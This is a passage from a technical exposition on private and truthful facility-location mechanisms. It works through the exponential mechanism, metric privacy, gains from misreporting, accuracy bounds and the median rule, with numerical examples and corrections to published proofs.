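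The noise provides privacy, which limits how much agents can gain by lying when they want something other than a short trip. It isn't what discourages lying by agents who only want a short trip. Suppose the planner uses Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, with scale 1/(nε). Misreporting by a distance d shifts the average by d/n, which changes this density by a factor of at most e^(εd), so an agent with any utility between 0 and 1 gains at most tanh(εd/2). The agent at 0.48 who wanted the facility on its side of the river raised its utility from 0 to 1 by reporting 0 to the plain average. With this noise at ε = 0.1, it would gain at most 0.024 from the same lie.

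For agents who do care about distance, d/n is usually a much smaller bound than the exponential mechanism's. With a thousand agents it is d/1000, while the best bound for the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1 is d/40 for an agent at the end of the street. That bound doesn't fall as the number of agents grows, because it uses nothing about the other reports.

### Metric privacy

Step 2 of the proof establishes more than ordinary privacy: it shows that the closer two addresses are, the harder it is to tell them apart from the placement. Privacy researchers later made this a definition in its own right. A mechanism satisfies metric privacy if, for *all* pairs of inputs x and x′ and every set S of outcomes,

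Pr[S, given x] ≤ e^(ε × distance between x and x′) × Pr[S, given x′].

Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and co-authors proposed the general form in 2013, three years after Nissim and colleagues used the same inequality for facilities. Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014), in *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy*, explain that ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the distance between two datasets is the number of entries that differ. They use geographical distance for phones that send a blurred location to an online service. The service may learn that somebody is around Paris, but not exactly where.

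On a street of length 1, no two addresses are more than 1 apart, so a mechanism that is metric-private with parameter ε is also ε-private in the ordinary sense. An ε-private mechanism need not be metric-private with parameter ε, and the rank score with two sites gives a counterexample. Under any metric-private mechanism, an agent gains at most D × tanh(εd/2) by lying, whatever its preferences, where d is the distance between its true and reported locations and D is the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes. The bound for the exponential mechanism is about half as large because that mechanism has bounded range.

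*Power Mechanism* (Vepakomma and Ponkshe, 2025) uses a version called Lipschitz privacy, which limits how fast the logarithm of an outcome's probability can change as the input moves. For smooth densities, this is a limit on the derivative of the log-density, which gives a quick check of step 2. As one report moves, the log-weight of a placement rises or falls at a rate of ε/2 and the log-normaliser changes at a rate of at most ε/2, so the log-density changes at a rate of at most ε.

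When more than one agent lies, the bound depends on how we measure the distance between two lists of reports. Hu, Nguyen and Rahimian (2026), who study how to pair private locations with public ones in *Matching Under Metric Privacy*, add up the distances that the individual points have moved. The exponential mechanism for facilities also satisfies metric privacy with this distance, because the reports can move one at a time. The bound on what a coalition member can gain then depends on the total distance between the members' true and reported locations, not on the number of liars. If ten agents each shift their reports by 0.05 at ε = 0.1, the total is 0.5 and no member can gain more than tanh(0.0125), or about 0.0125. The bound that only counts members allows each of them a gain of up to 0.462.

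In much of the work on metric privacy, each user adds the noise before sending anything, because the server is not trustworthy. Liu and Qiu (2026), in *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, assume that every user in this setting applies the mechanism faithfully. But an agent who wants to move a facility has a reason to skip the noise and send whichever location suits it best in place of the blurred one. The bounds on the agent's gain don't cover this, because they compare two inputs to the same random procedure, so they hold only if the planner makes the random draw.

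## How large the gain is in worked cases

With only a few agents, we can calculate how much an agent can gain by lying and compare it with the upper bounds. The gain nearly reaches the sharper bound when there are two possible sites, but stays far below it when the facility can go anywhere on the street.

### Two possible sites

The earlier example has sites at 0 and 1 and agents at 1/4 and 3/4. With ε = 1, if both agents report honestly, the mechanism chooses each site with probability 1/2, so the agent at 1/4 expects to travel 0.5.

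If that agent reports 0 instead, the social cost becomes 0.75 for site 0 and 1.25 for site 1. The weights are then 0.687 and 0.535, so the probability of site 0 rises from 0.500 to 0.562. Site 0 is 0.5 closer to the agent than site 1, so the agent gains 0.5 × 0.0622 = 0.0311.

The agent misreports its location by a distance d = 1/4, so the lemma's bound on the gain, 2εd, is 0.5. That bound is uninformative because the agent's best and worst outcomes differ by only 0.5. The sharper bound D × tanh(εd/4), with D = 0.5, is 0.0312, and the actual gain is 99.6% of that bound.

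| ε | Report | Probability of site 0 | Gain | D × tanh(εd/4) | 2εd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.0311 | 0.0312 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.531 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.506 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 1/8 | 0.503 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |

The exact gain in this example is tanh(εd/2)/4, where d is the size of the lie. This is close to εd/8 when εd is small, so in that range halving the lie roughly halves the gain, and dividing ε by ten divides the gain by about ten.

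The gain falls slightly short of the sharper bound because the honest draw is even. Dong and colleagues analyse bounded-range mechanisms by comparing them with randomised response, a survey technique in which people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with a fixed probability and falsely otherwise. A lie has its largest effect when it raises the probability of one outcome and lowers that of the other by the same factor, as in standard randomised response. For a lie with εd = 0.25, both log-ratios would then have size 0.125. In the example they are 0.117 for site 0 and −0.133 for site 1, so the lie has slightly less than the largest possible effect.

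The first agent's gain equals the loss to the agent at 3/4, who now expects to travel 0.0311 further. That agent has the same reason to exaggerate, and if it reports 1 while the first agent reports 0, the draw is even again and neither gains.

Adding agents does not necessarily shrink the gain. With fifty agents at 1/4 and fifty at 3/4, the two sites still tie, and one agent at 1/4 that reports 0 gains 0.0311. With sixty agents at 1/4 and forty at 3/4, the mechanism chooses site 0 with probability 0.9933 when everyone is honest. The same lie raises this probability to 0.9948, and the gain drops to 0.0007.

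### The missing payment

An agent can gain by misreporting its location under the exponential mechanism because it is not charged for how its report changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, prove that the same rule becomes exactly truthful if the planner can charge suitable payments. This requires agents to value money and distance on a common scale.

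Their proof borrows a fact from statistical physics. The exponential mechanism's distribution has the same form as the Gibbs measure, which describes how likely a particle is to be in each energy state, with social cost in the role of energy and 1/ε in the role of temperature. Among all possible lotteries over placements, it is the one that minimises

expected social cost − (2/ε) × entropy,

where entropy measures how evenly the lottery spreads its probability. An honest agent therefore gets a lottery that is best for the sum of its own distance, everybody else's reported distances and the entropy term. Huang and Kannan charge each agent for its effect on the last two, so that the agent wants to minimise the same total as the planner.

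In the two-site example, an agent that misreports its location as 0 adds 0.0311 to the other agent's expected distance. It also lowers the entropy from 0.6931 to 0.6854, and this drop, multiplied by 2/ε, adds a further 0.0155 to its payment. Its payment rises by 0.0466 in total while its own expected distance falls by 0.0311, so it ends up 0.0155 worse off than if it had been honest. Without payments, it would gain 0.0311 by misreporting.

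### Xiao's example on a continuous street

An agent can still gain by lying when the facility can be placed anywhere, rather than at one of only two sites. Xiao proves that, for a single facility on the interval from 0 to 1, the exponential mechanism is not exactly truthful for any ε > 0.

Nissim and colleagues had already shown that the exponential mechanism can reward lying, using a problem in which a seller sets a price for digital goods. Xiao considers that example somewhat artificial, because no mechanism for that problem is both truthful and efficient, with or without privacy. On the line, placing the facility at the left median is both, so the difficulty comes from the exponential mechanism itself. (Xiao also constructs a private mechanism for the line that is exactly truthful.)

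Xiao's example has two agents, at 0 and 2/3. If both are honest, every placement between them has a social cost of 2/3. The social cost rises to the right of 2/3, so the density is flat from 0 to 2/3 and then falls.

If the second agent reports 1, every placement on the street has a reported social cost of 1, so the draw is uniform for every ε. The agent's expected distance is the average of |2/3 − s| over the street, which is 2/9 + 1/18 = 5/18, or 0.2778.

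To calculate the honest agent's expected distance when ε = 1, we set the weight of each placement on the flat part to 1. A placement at distance u to the right of 2/3 then has weight e^(−u).

1. The total weight is 2/3 on the flat part and 1 − e^(−1/3) = 0.2835 on the rest, which makes 0.9501.
2. The weighted distances add up to 2/9 = 0.2222 on the flat part and 1 − (4/3)e^(−1/3) = 0.0446 on the rest, which makes 0.2668.
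3. The expected distance is 0.2668/0.9501 = 0.2809.

Reporting 1 therefore gains the agent 0.0031, or about three metres on a street one kilometre long. The bound 2εd is 0.667 for this lie, more than two hundred times the gain. The sharper bound is 0.055, eighteen times the gain.

A smaller exaggeration works slightly better. If the agent reports 0.9, its expected distance is 0.2777 and its gain is 0.0032.

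When ε is small, the gain from reporting 1 is close to ε/324. The gain is 0.00031 at ε = 0.1 and 0.025 at ε = 10. As ε grows without limit, the placement drawn under a truthful report approaches a uniform draw between 0 and 2/3, with an expected distance of 1/3, and the gain approaches 1/18, or 0.056. So even without privacy, the agent can gain by misreporting because of how the mechanism chooses among equally good placements.

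### A gap in the printed proof

To cover every ε, Xiao reduces the claim that lying pays to one inequality. His parameter is half the ε used here, so let a = ε/2. The honest agent travels further than 5/18 exactly when

4a²/3 + 9 − 5a − (a + 9)e^(−2a/3) > 0.

For a up to 1, he replaces the exponential with the first terms of its series and finds that the left side is positive. For a above 1, the exponential is less than 0.52, which lets him compare the left side with a quadratic that has no real roots.

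This second step contains an arithmetic slip. The terms −5a and −0.52a add up to −5.52a, but the printed quadratic has −4.48a. The corrected quadratic is negative for a between about 1.05 and 3.09, so the printed argument does not cover values of ε between about 2.1 and 6.2.

The inequality still holds there. Its left side and the first derivative of that side are both zero at a = 0, and the second derivative is

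(8/3) × (1 − (1 + a/6)e^(−2a/3)).

This is positive for every a > 0, because e^(2a/3) is larger than 1 + a/6. The left side therefore curves upward from zero and stays positive, which proves the claim for all ε.

### More than two agents

Xiao extends the example to any even number n by putting n/2 agents at 0, one at 2/3 and n/2 − 1 at 1. An agent at 0 and an agent at 1 together travel a total distance of 1 wherever the facility is, so each such pair adds 1 to the social cost of every placement, and this constant cancels against the normaliser. This leaves the two-agent example, so at ε = 1 the agent at 2/3 gains 0.0031 from reporting 1 whether there are two agents or a thousand.

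For an odd number of agents, it is enough to consider a single agent. Suppose it lives at 0.25 and ε = 1. If it reports truthfully, the density peaks at its home, but there is more street on the right than on the left, and its expected distance is 0.2890. If it reports 0, placements at the far end become less likely and its expected distance falls to 0.2847, a gain of 0.0043. Adding pairs of agents at 0 and 1 gives an example for every odd n.

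### How fast a short lie pays

A single formula explains all these examples. Let p be the probability that the facility lands to the right of the agent's home when the agent is honest. Let R be the agent's expected distance when it lands on the right, and L its expected distance when it lands on the left. If the agent shifts its report to the left by a very small amount, it gains, per unit of the shift,

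ε × p(1 − p) × (R − L).

If this is negative, the agent gains at the same rate by shifting its report right instead. The derivation is based on how the density changes when the report moves right by a tiny distance h.

1. Every placement on the right is now closer to the report by h, so its weight rises by the fraction εh/2. Every placement on the left is further away by h, so its weight falls by the same fraction.
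2. The normaliser is the total weight. It changes by the fraction (εh/2) × (p − (1 − p)), or (εh/2)(2p − 1).
3. Subtracting the second change from the first, the probability of every placement on the right rises by the fraction ε(1 − p)h, and the probability of every placement on the left falls by the fraction εph.
4. Placements on the right contributed pR to the expected distance and now contribute εp(1 − p)Rh more. Placements on the left contributed (1 − p)L and now contribute εp(1 − p)Lh less. The agent's expected distance therefore changes by εp(1 − p)(R − L)h.

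A move to the left reverses the sign, which gives the formula. Step 3 also explains why the gains are so small. The agent's report can only make all placements on one side more likely and all those on the other side less likely, in the same proportion whether they are near or far, so the agent cannot use it to favour the placements near its home.

In the two-site example, p = 1/2, R = 3/4 and L = 1/4, so at ε = 1 the rate of gain is 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. Multiplying this by the length of the lie, 1/4, gives an estimated gain of 0.03125, compared with an actual gain of 0.0311. The estimate is slightly high because the lie makes the draw uneven, which reduces p(1 − p) from 0.250 to 0.246.

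In Xiao's example at ε = 1, p = 0.298, R = 0.157 and L = 0.333. The rate is −0.0368, so the agent gains by shifting its report to the right. For a report 0.01 too far right, the formula gives a gain of 0.00037, and the actual gain is 0.00035. Extending the same rate to a report of 1 gives 0.0123, four times the actual gain.

The rate changes as the report moves away from the agent's home because the two sides are divided at the report, not at the home. The formula still holds if p is the probability of landing to the right of the report, and R and L are the average distances *from the agent's home* to placements on either side of the report. As Xiao's agent moves its report towards 1, the placements it makes more likely are further and further from its home. At a report of about 0.89, R and L are both 0.2777 and the rate is zero. This is the agent's best report, and exaggerating further reduces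 the gain.

The formula also gives a shorter proof of Xiao's theorem. In his example, L is 1/3 for every ε because the density is flat to the left of 2/3. On the right, the density falls over an interval of length 1/3, so R is less than 1/6. Since R and L differ and the facility may land on either side, the agent always gains from a small misreport.

### Who can gain and who cannot

On a continuous street, if R is larger than L when the agent reports honestly, the agent can gain by shifting its report to the left but not to the right. If R is smaller, the reverse holds. If the two are equal, no misreport benefits the agent.

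To see why, suppose R is at most L and the agent reports a point b to the left of its home. Placements to the left of b are at least L away on average, since they are the more distant part of the left side. Placements to the right of b are either between b and home, and so closer than any placement to the left of b, or to the right of home, where the average distance is R. Moving the report left therefore makes the more distant group more likely at every step.

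Agents at either end of the street, such as the agent at 0 in Xiao's example, cannot gain by misreporting. For an agent at 0, every location to the left of a false report is closer than every location to the right of it, and moving the report further from 0 makes the closer locations less likely to be chosen.

Other agents gain little if they are nearly sure which side of them the facility will fall on, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. If a thousand agents are evenly spaced along the street and ε = 0.1, their social cost is close to 1000 × ((s − 1/2)² + 1/4), so the placement follows a bell curve centered at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

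| Agent's home | Probability that the facility lands on the right | R | L | Initial gain per unit of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.841 | 0.129 | 0.053 | 0.0010 |
| 0.25 | 0.994 | 0.252 | 0.032 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.400 | 0.023 | 0.000001 |

The agent in the middle is as unsure as possible which side the facility will land on, but its average distance to the facility is the same on either side. The agent at 0.1 would be much closer to the facility if it could move it from the right to the left, but the facility almost never lands close enough to the agent's home for the report to matter. The agent at 0.4 can gain the most of the four. Its best report, about 0.32, gains it 0.000027, or just under three centimetres on a street one kilometre long.

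In a crowd like this, lowering ε does not reduce that figure. The standard deviation of the placement is 1/√(εn). An agent one standard deviation from the middle gains at a rate proportional to ε times the standard deviation, and the length of its best lie is proportional to the standard deviation. Its gain is therefore proportional to ε × 1/(εn) = 1/n, and is about 0.027/n. A smaller ε reduces each report's influence, but it also spreads out the draw, so an agent further from the middle can no longer be sure which side of it the placement will fall on. This holds until the draw spreads across the whole street. After that, the gain falls in proportion to ε, as in Xiao's example.

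### How loose the bounds are

| Example | Gain | D × tanh(εd/4) | 2εd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites, agent at 0.25 reports 0, ε = 1 | 0.0311 | 0.0312 | 0.500 |
| Xiao's agent at 2/3 reports 1, ε = 1 | 0.0031 | 0.0554 | 0.667 |
| Lone agent at 0.25 reports 0, ε = 1 | 0.0043 | 0.0468 | 0.500 |
| One of a thousand, at 0.4, reports 0.32, ε = 0.1 | 0.000027 | 0.0012 | 0.016 |

In the formula for the rate, the factor p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 and R − L is at most D, so the rate never exceeds εD/4. This agrees with the sharper bound of Dεd/4 for a lie of length d. To come close to that bound, the agent must face a nearly even chance of its best and worst outcomes, with nothing in between, which is possible with two sites.

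On a continuous street, the density cannot split into one cluster at the agent's home and another at the far end, because the social cost has a single lowest point or flat bottom and the density therefore has a single peak or plateau. If the draw is close to uniform, an agent at t has R = (1 − t)/2 and L = t/2, and the rate is close to ε × t(1 − t)(1 − 2t)/2. This is largest at t ≈ 0.21, where the agent gains 0.048ε per unit of a short lie. The sharper bound for that agent is 0.197ε per unit, about four times the actual gain, and the 2εd bound is about forty times the gain.

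## What a small ε costs in the quality of the placement

Lowering ε tightens every bound on how much an agent can gain by lying, but it also makes the facility's position on the street more random. If a thousand agents all live at 0.5, the exponential mechanism places the facility an average of 0.02 away from them at ε = 0.1 and 0.16 away at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001 the average distance is 0.24, close to the 0.25 that would result from choosing the position uniformly at random.

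### How far the average cost can exceed the optimum

Nissim and colleagues bound this loss for K facilities. If all reports are true, the expected average cost exceeds the lowest possible average cost by at most

(6/(nε)) × ln(e + (nε)^(K+1)).

The proof, from McSherry and Talwar, shows that good placements take up enough of the street and that bad ones are exponentially unlikely. The proof for one facility follows, with a margin α to be chosen at the end.

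1. Moving the facility by α changes each agent's distance by at most α. Every placement within α of the best one therefore has an average cost within α of the optimum. These good placements cover a length of at least α, provided α is at most 1/2.
2. Call a placement bad if its average cost exceeds the optimum by more than 2α. The density depends on n times the average cost, so at a bad placement it is less than e^(−nεα/2) times the density at any good one.
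3. The bad placements cover at most the whole street, which has length 1. The probability of a bad placement is therefore at most e^(−nεα/2)/α.
4. Set α = (2/(nε)) × ln(e + (nε)²). The probability in step 3 is then less than α. The excess is at most 1 for a bad placement and at most 2α for any other, so the expected excess is at most 3α, which is the stated bound.

K appears in the exponent because a placement of K facilities is a list of K points, and the good lists have a volume of at least α^K.

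The bound is weak for small populations. At n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 0.55 over the optimum, while ignoring the reports and building at 0.5 gives an excess of at most 0.5.

For a single facility, we can remove the logarithm because the social cost is a convex function of the placement. Let φ(s) be ε/2 times the amount by which the social cost of s exceeds the minimum, so that the density is proportional to e^(−φ). Let s* be the best placement, where φ = 0. Convexity gives φ(s) ≤ (s − s*) × φ′(s). Multiplying both sides by e^(−φ) and integrating the right side by parts shows that the integral of φe^(−φ) is at most the integral of e^(−φ). The expected value of φ is therefore at most 1, and

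expected excess in social cost ≤ 2/ε, or 2/(nε) per agent.

The thousand agents at 0.5 come very close to this limit. At ε = 0.1, one private placement costs the whole population at most 20 street lengths of extra travel, however many agents share them. (With two or more facilities the social cost is not convex, so this argument doesn't apply.)

| Agents, at ε = 0.1 | Excess average cost, bound of Nissim and colleagues | Excess average cost, 2/(nε) | Gain from a lie of length d, 2εd |
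|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.2d |
| 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.2d |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.0002 | 0.2d |

Nissim and colleagues show that if every agent reports a location within β of its true one, the bound on the excess grows by at most 2β. One β arises because an agent's real trip can be up to β longer than its reported one, and the other because the shortest possible average trip can be up to β longer for the reported locations than for the true ones.

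### Choosing ε

McSherry and Talwar did not explain how to set ε, and Nissim and colleagues list this among the shortcomings of their approach. Suppose a planner tolerates a gain of at most g from any lie and an excess average cost of at most c. For one facility, the two sharper bounds turn these tolerances into limits on ε:

- A lie gains at most tanh(ε/4), which is less than ε/4, so ε may be as large as 4g.
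- The excess is at most 2/(nε), so ε must be at least 2/(nc).

Some ε satisfies both conditions if n is at least 1/(2gc).

If the street is one kilometre long and the planner tolerates a gain of 20 metres and an excess of 50 metres, then g = 0.02 and c = 0.05. In that case ε can be at most 0.08, and 500 agents are enough. Using the two published bounds, 2εd and the one with the logarithm, the planner would instead need ε = 0.01 and about 180,000 agents.

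With 10,000 agents, any ε between 0.004 and 0.08 meets the same two tolerances, so the planner can choose within that range according to how much privacy the residents want. With fifty agents, the product of g and c has to be at least 0.01. The planner could, for example, set ε = 0.4 and accept values of g and c that are each a tenth of the street's length.

In a large population, the gain from misreporting and the excess can both be small. If the planner sets ε = 1/√n, the gain is at most 1/(4√n) and the excess is at most 2/√n. For 10,000 agents, these bounds are 0.0025 and 0.02.

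This method guards against the worst possible set of other reports. With the thousand evenly spaced agents from earlier, a planner who lowered ε from 0.1 only to discourage lying would make the placement less accurate without discouraging lying any further, until the random draw was spread over most of the street.

### Who bears the cost

The average loss can be small even when a few people lose a lot, so Fish and colleagues compare a private placement with the median in two ways. SWDIFF is the rise in social cost, which is a total and must be divided by n to be comparable with the bounds above. FAIR is the largest increase in distance that any single agent suffers.

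When the number of agents is odd, FAIR equals the distance between the placement and the median, and SWDIFF equals that distance plus twice the sum of the distances from the placement to the agents between it and the median. The formula for FAIR holds because moving the facility away from the median lengthens the median agent's trip by exactly the distance moved, and no other agent's trip by more.

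With the five agents at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, moving the facility from 0.5 to 0.7 makes three agents travel 0.2 further and two travel 0.2 less, so FAIR and SWDIFF are both 0.2. Moving it to 0.85 instead puts it 0.05 past the agent at 0.8, so FAIR is 0.35 and SWDIFF is 0.35 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.45.

### Two report lists that no private rule can serve

Fish and colleagues prove that, for every ε-private rule, there is a list of reports on which the rule places the facility at least half the street's length from the median with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This bound is 0.475 at ε = 0.1 and 0.269 at ε = 1, and adding agents does not lower it.

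Suppose 501 agents live at 0 and 500 at 1, so the median is 0. If one agent moves from 0 to 1, the median becomes 1. Let p be the probability that the facility lands in the left half before the move.

1. Under the first list, the facility is at least 1/2 from the median with probability at least 1 − p.
2. Under the second list, landing in the left half is the error. By privacy, its probability is at least e^(−ε) × p.
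3. Raising p lowers the first error and raises the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, and each is then 1/(1 + e^ε).

(The proof that Fish and colleagues print has a minimum where step 3 needs the larger error, but the theorem is correct.)

This failure barely hurts the group. Under the first list, the social cost of a placement s is 501s + 500(1 − s) = 500 + s, which rises by only 0.2% from one end of the street to the other. The exponential mechanism therefore draws the placement almost uniformly, and at ε = 0.1 the placement lands in the far half with probability 0.494. This raises the average cost by about 0.0005 in expectation.

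The two placements differ in who travels. With the facility at 0.5, everyone travels half the street, while at the median, 501 agents don't travel and 500 travel the full length of the street. FAIR gives the placement at 0.5 a poor value because it uses the median as its baseline and doesn't count the unequal trips that the median produces.

### Scoring placements by rank

On more ordinary data, a private rule can choose a placement much closer to the median. Fish and colleagues do this with DPExpMed, a mechanism that uses the rank score described earlier. A placement's loss is roughly the number of agents between it and the median, and a placement beyond all the agents gets the maximum loss, (n + 1)/2.

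This loss fails if used directly when everybody lives at one point, because every other placement has the same maximum loss and the draw is uniform. DPExpMed therefore scores each placement by the lowest loss within a distance α = 1/(nε) of it, so a band around the shared address counts as good. The mechanism only has to sort the reports, pick one of at most n + 1 stretches of constant loss, and draw a uniform point within it.

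Ranks locate the median of an evenly spread population much better than social cost does. Near the median, the average cost grows with the square of the displacement, so the exponential mechanism hardly distinguishes between nearby placements. The rank loss grows in proportion to the displacement. These are approximate values for evenly spaced agents at ε = 0.1:

| Agents | Average displacement, social cost | Average displacement, DPExpMed | Rise in social cost, social cost | Rise in social cost, DPExpMed |
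|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.022 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.0022 | 10 | 0.088 |
| 100,000 | 0.0080 | 0.00022 | 10 | 0.0088 |

This accuracy comes with a weaker guarantee against short lies. For the rank score, the earlier bound on the change in the distribution, εd/α, becomes nε²d. With a thousand agents and ε = 0.1, this is 10d, which improves on the best general limit on the gain, tanh(ε/4) ≈ 0.025, only for lies shorter than 0.0025. For a lie of 0.01, the limit is therefore 0.025, compared with 0.00025 under the social-cost score.

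### The best that any private rule can do on ordinary data

Because no private rule can stay near the median on every list, Fish and colleagues require privacy for all lists but accuracy only for well-behaved ones. Privacy has to cover unusual data as well, since its purpose includes protecting people who don't fit the pattern. They study two families:

- In a *collapsing* list, the gaps between neighbouring agents never widen on the way towards the median.
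- In a *nearly single-peaked* list, the share of agents to the left of any point is within λ of the share under some density that peaks at its own median. A random sample of 1,000 agents from such a density satisfies this with λ = 0.043 in at least 95% of cases, and λ shrinks like 1/√n.

The next table gives their bounds for a street of length 1, without constant factors. The lower bounds apply to every ε-private rule, and β is the probability of a worse result.

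| | Collapsing lists | Nearly single-peaked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement, lower bound | ln(1/β)/(nε) | ln(1/β)/(nε) + λ |
| Displacement, DPExpMed | ln(1/β)/(nε) | ln(nλ/β)/(nε) + λ |
| Rise in social cost, lower bound | ln²(1/β)/(nε²) | ln²(1/β)/(nε²) + λ |
| Rise in social cost, DPExpMed | ln²(1/β)/(nε²) | ln²(nλ/β)/(nε²) + (λ/ε) × ln(nλ/β) |

The lower bounds come from pairs of lists that are close together but have different medians. For example, if the twenty rightmost of 1,001 evenly spaced agents move to 0.49, the median shifts from 0.50 to 0.49, and the new list is still collapsing. Changing twenty reports can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(20ε), which is 7.4 at ε = 0.1. Every 0.1-private rule therefore has at least one of the two lists on which it misses the median by at least 0.005 with probability at least 1/(1 + 7.4), or about 12%.

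The extra λ comes from lists with an empty gap beside the median, where changing one report can move the median across the gap. With a thousand agents and λ = 0.043, the gap can be about 0.04 long. Given two such lists that differ in one report, a 0.1-private rule misses the median of at least one by about 0.02 or more with probability at least 0.475. Random samples rarely have such a long gap there. If the density is reasonably high at the median, neighbouring reports are typically about 1/n apart, so the λ term is pessimistic for most real samples.

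The published bounds on DPExpMed's social cost need a correction when many agents share a location. The proof uses the smoothed loss to count the agents that the facility has moved past, but that loss is zero everywhere within α of the median, even if half the population lives there. When all n agents live at 0.5, DPExpMed draws almost uniformly from the band of width 2α around them. The average displacement is α/2, so the social cost rises by nα/2 = 1/(2ε). At ε = 0.1 this increase is 5 for any large n, whereas the published bound would fall to zero as n grows.

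Narrowing the band to α = 1/(nε)² fixes this. The agents inside the band then add at most nα = 1/(nε²) to the social cost, and the bounds in the table hold again with somewhat larger logarithms. The main conclusion of Fish and colleagues still holds in this form, so on well-behaved data one private rule comes close to the best possible result on both measures. This conclusion is for pure ε-privacy, and they note that similar median problems can behave quite differently if the definition allows a small δ.

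### When agents report rankings

Sometimes the planner has a short list of sites and asks each agent only to rank them by distance. Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three*, study private rules for this case. They judge a rule by its distortion, the ratio of its expected social cost to the best site's, in the worst case over all locations that fit the rankings.

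With two sites A and B, no ε-private rule has finite distortion. If everyone ranks A first, they may all live at A, which makes the best social cost zero. Any chance of choosing B would then make the distortion infinite, so a rule with finite distortion must choose B with probability 0. Under ε-privacy that probability stays 0 when one report changes, so it is still 0 after every report has changed in turn. This contradicts the case where everyone ranks B first, in which the rule must choose B with certainty by the same argument.

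A positive δ removes the contradiction. Each changed report can then raise the probability of B from p to at most e^ε × p + δ. This probability has to climb from 0 to 1 in n steps, so Sakaue and colleagues obtain

δ ≥ 1/(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((n−1)ε)).

At ε = 0, this minimum δ is 1/n. Choosing an agent at random and building at that agent's favourite site achieves it, with a distortion of at most 3 − 2/n. For a thousand agents at ε = 0.1, the minimum δ is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The restriction matters in practice only when ε is around 1/n.

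For any number of sites k, Sakaue and colleagues also construct a private rule whose distortion is below 3 by a fixed amount, but the improvement they can guarantee is only about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The rule's ε is of order (ln k + ln(1/δ) + 1)/n, so it is very private when the population n is large. It draws from a set of lists far too large for a computer to enumerate.

The impossibility result for two sites depends on measuring loss as a ratio to the optimum. Suppose a thousand agents live at site 0, the other site is at 1, and the planner runs the exponential mechanism on their reported locations at ε = 0.1. It picks the wrong site with probability 2 × 10⁻²². The ratio is infinite because the optimum is zero, but the expected extra distance per agent is 2 × 10⁻²² times the distance between the sites.

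## The median: no lie gains, yet one report can move the facility far

A planner who doesn't need privacy can put a single facility on a street at the lowest possible social cost and still leave agents nothing to gain by lying. The planner sorts the reports and builds at the middle one, or at the left one of the two middle reports if n is even. (The privacy literature also has an unrelated algorithm for answering database queries called "the median mechanism".)

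### Why no lie gains and no placement is better

The proof of exact truthfulness uses the same three cases as Peng and Zhou (2024) in *Mechanism Design for Congested Facility Location*. With the other reports fixed, let m be the median when the agent is honest.

- An agent at m has the facility at home and cannot do better.
- An agent to the left of m leaves the median unchanged with any report up to m. A report beyond m can only move the median to the right, away from the agent.
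- An agent to the right of m faces the mirror image.

With the five agents at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the median places the facility at 0.5, and the agent at 0.2 travels 0.3. If that agent reports 0, the median is still 0.5. If it reports 0.6, the median becomes 0.6 and the agent travels 0.4, which is 0.1 farther than if it had told the truth. Under the average, the same agent gained 0.04 by reporting 0.

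The median minimises the social cost, which we can show by pairing the leftmost agent with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. Two agents at a and b together travel at least |a − b|, and exactly that if the facility is between them. The median lies between the members of every pair, so every pair travels its minimum. If n is odd, the one unpaired agent is at the median and doesn't travel. In the example, the pairs travel 0.8 and 0.6, which gives the social cost of 1.40 from earlier.

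### Influence and gain

In economics, an agent's menu, or option set, is the set of placements it can bring about when the other reports are fixed. For the median with n odd, the menu is the interval between the two middle reports of the other agents. The agent at 0.2 faces reports of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so its menu runs from 0.5 to 0.8. The median is the point on the menu nearest to the agent's report. An honest agent therefore gets the point nearest to its home, and a lie can only get it another point on the same menu.

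Every deterministic truthful rule gives an honest agent the nearest point on its menu, as Fotakis and Tzamos (2012) explain in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*. Otherwise, the agent could gain by sending the report that produces that point.

A truthful mechanism can give an agent a menu of any length. In the earlier example from Fish and colleagues, 501 agents live at 0 and 500 at 1, so the median is 0. For an agent at 0, the other reports split evenly between 0 and 1, so its menu is the whole street. If it reported 1, the facility would move there and the agent would have to travel the street's full length. An agent at 1 would welcome that move, but its menu contains only 0.

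So a single report can have the largest possible influence on the placement, even though no agent can gain by lying. The agents who can move the facility already have it at their own location. The exponential mechanism instead limits gains by giving every agent little influence, including those who would benefit from moving the facility.

Like every deterministic rule that depends on the reports, the median is not differentially private for any finite ε. In this example, an observer who knows every report except one from an agent at 0 can work out the missing report from the facility's location. Even on ordinary data, the median is always some agent's exact reported location.

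Influence also matters when an agent makes a mistake. If one of the 501 agents reports the wrong end of the street, the facility moves all the way to 1, which barely changes the social cost but reverses who has to travel. Under the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1, the same mistake raises the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%.

### Phantom votes

The median is one member of a large family of truthful rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, characterised this family for agents with single-peaked preferences. Such an agent has one favourite location and likes a placement less the further it is from there in either direction, though the agent may mind a move to the left more than an equal move to the right. Because preferences are restricted to be single-peaked, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to these rules.

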